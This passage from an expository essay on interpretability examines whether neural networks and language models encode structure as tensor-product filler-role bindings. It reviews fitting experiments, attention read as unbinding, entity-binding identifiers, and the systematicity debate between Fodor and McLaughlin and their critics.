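To check whether the edits only change a word's position in the sequence, the researchers compared pairs of edits that make the same change in linear order but different changes in grammar. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place and into the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from describing the object noun to describing the noun after "behind". If only word order mattered, the edit vectors for the two cases would be interchangeable. Matching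 edits worked 94% to 100% of the time. Swapped edits worked at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 comparisons, but 38% to 61% of the time in the other four, all with relative clauses. Grammar clearly matters, though some of the effect may still come from linear order.

### Pairs the fit never saw

A good fit doesn't show that a network combines fillers with roles. A network could have unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", as in the crude scheme of early word-recognition models. A tensor code can reproduce this scheme. If every filler and role has a one-hot vector, each pair has its own entry in the matrix, and W can assign any vector to it.

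The two possibilities differ for pairs that the fit has not seen. McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the fitting data, such as the letter C in third position, and tested the fit on inputs that contain them. If the network has unrelated vectors for its pairs, the fitting data contain no information about the missing ones. The best strategy is then to place all the familiar items and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds 1 time in n! with n unseen pairs. Tests on two artificial encoders confirmed this reasoning, as the fit generalised when the encoder was a real tensor code and failed when it had a random vector for each pair.

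Trained networks behaved more like the tensor code. On five-word lists in which all five pairs were unseen, fits to the middle layers of three language models reached 86% to 90% accuracy, compared with less than 1% for guessing. (The paper's table labels these lists as sentences, but its sentence test has at most four unseen pairs.) These figures depend on a penalty that makes the fit use as few filler and role dimensions as possible. Without it, accuracy was 0%, because the fit had enough dimensions to treat every pair separately.

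For GPT-OSS, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 94% on syllogisms, 100% on code and all three language tasks, and only 43% on arithmetic, against a guessing rate of 50%. These figures come from the data that the researchers used to choose the strength of the penalty, but the separate test data gave the same pattern, with accuracy clearly above guessing on every task except arithmetic.

### Several tools from one fit

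Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor codes to three kinds of recurrent network that copied or reversed sequences of six digits from a vocabulary of 20. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97%, and R², the proportion of the variation in the states that the fit reproduces, averaged 0.94. One reversing network had an R² of only 0.83, yet every output was correct, so its decoder ignores much of what the fit misses.

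They then used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was 0.90 or higher for three models that turn sentences into vectors for search, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the full-stop vectors of three language models.

Only three words vary in these sentences, and the fit for language models has enough dimensions to give every word its own vector in every role. It can therefore reproduce whatever each word contributes by itself. Unless training stopped well short of the best fit, most of the missing 26% to 36% must depend on combinations of words. A sum of separate word-role pairs cannot reproduce that part, whichever binding method is used. One possible explanation, which Zhang and McCoy suggest for a related result, is that a pair can be present to a greater or lesser degree, while the fit treats it as either present or absent.

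From each fit they derived three tools that researchers usually build separately:

- A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property, such as the subject, from a state. The fit yields one by approximately inverting W, unbinding the role and comparing the result with the filler vectors. These probes mostly came close to the trained ones.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list. The fit yields one with a feature for each role-filler pair. It reproduced 92% to 99% of the variation, compared with 97% to 99% for standard autoencoders.
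- Activation patching copies a state from one prompt into another and measures how far the answer changes. Instead of running the model on both prompts, Zhang and McCoy computed the difference between the states from the fit. The effects had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in all three language models.

The same account of the states therefore supports several methods. But the test was easy, because every sentence had the same template and the researchers knew in advance which three words varied.

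### What a good fit leaves open

In all these 2026 experiments, people chose the roles. For the GPT-OSS tasks, a hand-written parser assigned each token a role such as "second element of the list y", so part of the analysis came before the fit. The inputs also came from templates or small grammars. An earlier method by Soulos and colleagues learned the roles, but nobody has yet applied it to the range of text that language models handle.

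A successful fit can also use more roles than the network does. If a network only counts positions from the left, a fit with positions from both ends will still succeed, because it can give the same vector to all roles with the same position from the left.

The main limit on the inference is that a good fit from DISCOVER does not show which binding operation a network uses. Every bilinear binding is a linear image of the tensor product, as explained in the section on fixed-size codes, and DISCOVER includes a learned linear map. It therefore fits a network that uses circular convolution or an elementwise product as well as one that uses the full outer product. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that networks multiply fillers with roles and add the results.

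In most of these experiments, the alternative codes may not differ in a way that matters to the network. Zhang and McCoy's sentences have 159 possible filler-role pairs (77 subjects, 5 verbs and 77 objects), and a state of OLMo 2 13B has 5,120 numbers. With random vectors, circular convolution would almost surely give 159 linearly independent pair vectors in that space, and so would almost any other binding. An invertible linear map would then turn one code into another, and a linear readout could recover the same fillers from each.

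Two kinds of experiment could distinguish a tensor code from a closed binding. The first is to store longer lists. Lists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 300 have 6,000 possible word-position pairs, and a state of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers. If the word vectors are independent, no linear readout can recover every word exactly. An exact code would have to use fewer independent word vectors or fail beyond some length, while a closed binding with long random vectors would show errors that grow gradually with the number of words. The second is to store nested structures, since a tensor code needs new dimensions for each level and a closed binding doesn't. The fits so far don't test this because they use one flat list of pairs, even for sentences with embedded clauses.

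Zhang and McCoy's probes give some evidence against exact linear codes in certain networks. Their recurrent networks had states of at least 256 numbers, and 120 dimensions are enough to store six digits from a vocabulary of 20 exactly. Trained probes read nearly every digit correctly from the simplest type of network. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a type with learned gates that control how much of the state to keep. In a GRU that had learned to reverse sequences, the probe for the first digit was right only 59% of the time, although the network's own decoder almost always got that digit right. Better training might improve the probe, but a probe should have had no difficulty if the state were an exact code with independent roles.

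### Order stored as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) examines GRUs that memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, represented the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction. The researchers call these onion representations, because the tokens lie in layers of different sizes and any direction cuts through several layers. Networks with 128 units or more stored each position in its own linear subspace, though the researchers found that these states were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms.

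A simplified version shows how such a code can work. Suppose the state for three tokens is

f₁ + 0.1 f₂ + 0.01 f₃

The first token contributes the largest term, so the decoder can identify it by comparing the state with the vocabulary. The decoder then subtracts f₁, which leaves f₂ as the largest term, and repeats the process. No fixed matrix can extract f₂, because the contribution of f₁ is ten times as large and lies in the same space. The code resembles the earlier example that packs a string into one number, and it needs similar precision.

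This is a counterexample to the view that networks store every feature as a direction, but less clearly a counterexample to filler-role coding. The simplified code is a tensor code in which each role vector has a single component, 1, 0.1 or 0.01. The roles are multiples of one another, so linear unbinding fails, but the state is still a sum of fillers multiplied by roles, and DISCOVER could fit it perfectly. Zhang and McCoy make a similar point about their own GRUs, which linear probes could not fully decode although the tensor fit preserved the output. The small GRUs in the 2026 experiments had 64 units and also copied sequences, so a code of this type may underlie their near-perfect fits.

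### Binding spread over several vectors

A transformer doesn't have to pack a whole sentence into one vector. It keeps a vector for each token and uses attention to combine them. Each earlier token supplies a key, which serves as an address, and a value, which is the content to retrieve. The current token supplies a query. In the simplest form, attention adds up the values, weighting each by the inner product of its key with the query:

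(k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q

The bracket on the right is a tensor code with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and the query is the cue that unbinds it. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) worked out this connection in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. Ordinary transformers differ in two ways. They pass the inner products through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights and exaggerates the differences between them, so weak matches contribute little. They also keep all the keys and values instead of adding them into one matrix, so their memory grows with the text instead of filling up as a fixed-size code does.

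Yeung and colleagues reached a similar interpretation using closed bindings made of matrix blocks. Knittel and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 through the lens of vector symbolic architectures*, report evidence that GPT-2 uses parts of its architecture in ways that resemble binding and superposition. The equation shows that attention can unbind, but it holds for any keys and values, including those of an untrained network, so only experiments on trained models can show what they bind.

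In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) gave models prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The results suggest that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding identifier, to the vector for each name and a matching tag to the vector for that person's country. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his. When the researchers swapped the tags by adding and subtracting vectors, the model answered as if Alice and Bob had swapped countries. They found this mechanism in all sufficiently large models of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

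Here the code for a word in its role is the sum f + r, not a product. This is enough when each vector contains one word and one tag. If a vector contained two pairs, the sum f₁ + r₁ + f₂ + r₂ would not show which word goes with which tag. A transformer can avoid this by keeping the pairs in separate vectors.

DISCOVER can't distinguish the two schemes for vectors that hold one pair. If we append a 1 to every filler and role vector, their outer product contains the original filler and role vectors as well as the products of their entries, and W can discard the products. This fit would even generalise to unseen pairs. The evidence for multiplication therefore comes from vectors that must hold several pairs, such as the states of recurrent networks and the vectors for full stops. In GPT-OSS, a simple tag on the moved word also wouldn't explain why changing that word's vector alone was much less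 effective than changing the later tokens' vectors too.

Later work complicates the picture of a single tag:

- Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, located the tags in a small subspace that encodes the order in which the pairs appear. Moving a state along it made the model choose a different pair's attribute.
- Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to follow chains of variable assignments. It first guessed, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned a general method, in which attention moves information between token vectors that serve as an addressable memory.
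- Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2026), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models and found that order becomes an unreliable cue in the middle of long lists. The models then also use the content of the partner (finding "Ann" through the "pie" she loves) and a direct pointer to the answer. A model that combines the three mechanisms agreed with the language models' predictions 95% of the time.

These mechanisms are ways for a model to retrieve one item from a list of pairs, while the DISCOVER experiments test what a vector contains. A network can use both tags to connect tokens and tensor products to summarise a sentence in one vector.

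### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and argued that neural networks don't explain it. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky's tensor codes in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), with an argument that has five steps:

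1. Systematicity is a psychological law. To explain it, a theory has to show why minds must be systematic, and an example of a systematic network is not enough.
2. Classical symbol systems meet this demand, because a complex symbol contains its parts. Whenever the expression for "John loves Mary" occurs in the system, so does the expression for "John", and processes can respond to it.
3. In a tensor code, the parts are not present in this sense. The network's activity is the sum, and the vectors for the separate pairs do not occur as activity patterns.
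4. Something that does not occur can't cause anything. The parts therefore can't explain what the network does.
5. Nothing about networks forces them to be systematic. One can wire a network that represents both sentences, but one can equally wire a network that represents only one of them.

The worked example of "ab" illustrates the third step. Both letters contribute to the entry 2.8 in its matrix, and no unit's activity equals either contribution. The matrix also doesn't determine a unique set of fillers and roles. Its fillers are (1, 2) and (3, −1) with the original roles, but (2.8, 1.4) and (2.4, −0.8) with one-hot roles.

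Tim van Gelder's *Compositionality* (1990) answers the third step, although he was responding to Fodor and Pylyshyn's earlier paper. He distinguishes two ways for a representation to have parts. In concatenative systems, such as written sentences, the parts physically occur in the whole. Functional compositionality requires only general, reliable procedures for building the whole from the parts and recovering the parts from the whole. Gödel numbering is functional in this sense because it encodes a formula as a single integer, and factoring that integer recovers the symbols. Tensor codes with independent roles also qualify. A process can be sensitive to such structure without first extracting the parts. For example, the network by Legendre and colleagues turns a sentence's parse into its meaning with one matrix.

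In *Constituent Structure and Explanation in an Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Smolensky accepts that the units and connections cause all of the network's behavior and that the parts of a structure play no separate causal role. But he argues that the parts are still needed to explain why the network computes the function it does. The same weights perform car on every tree because each tree is a sum of bound pairs. A description of the individual unit activities would predict each output without explaining why the outputs follow a common pattern.

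On the fifth step, a defender can make tensor binding part of the theory. If a mind forms all its thoughts with the same binding operation and role vectors, then vectors for John, Mary, agent and patient are enough to represent both sentences. Critics can reply that this assumes what needed explaining. But classical theories have the same problem, as Kenneth Aizawa argued in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). A grammar that allows only "John" as a subject is also a classical symbol system, so classical architecture by itself doesn't guarantee systematicity either.

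The experiments with trained networks bear on the fourth step. When the researchers subtracted the vector for one pair and added the vector for another, GPT-OSS usually behaved as if that part of the input had changed. A part can therefore have a predictable effect on behaviour even though it never occurs as a separate pattern of activity. Fodor and McLaughlin could correctly answer that the edit changed the whole state and that only the whole state had effects, but that does not explain why the researchers could predict the effect from a description in terms of parts.

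On the fifth step, the results partly support Fodor and McLaughlin. Networks learned role-filler codes that nobody had built in, but the same types of network kept little information about input order when they learned to sort. Whether a network encodes structure depends on its training. Training could still explain systematic behaviour in creatures whose tasks all reward it, but systematicity would then result from learning rather than from the architecture.

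The tests with unseen pairs also don't show that a network handles new combinations, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the fit, not from the networks' training. Other studies have found that networks often fail on combinations absent from their training. In Kim and Linzen (2020), networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues use word vectors to illustrate how both findings could be true. A table of word vectors can have regular relations, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, because training has shaped every entry. But if "queen" never appears in the training text, training won't move its vector to the right place. A stricter experiment would withhold a pair from the network's training, predict the state for that pair from a fit to the others, and check whether the network produces it.
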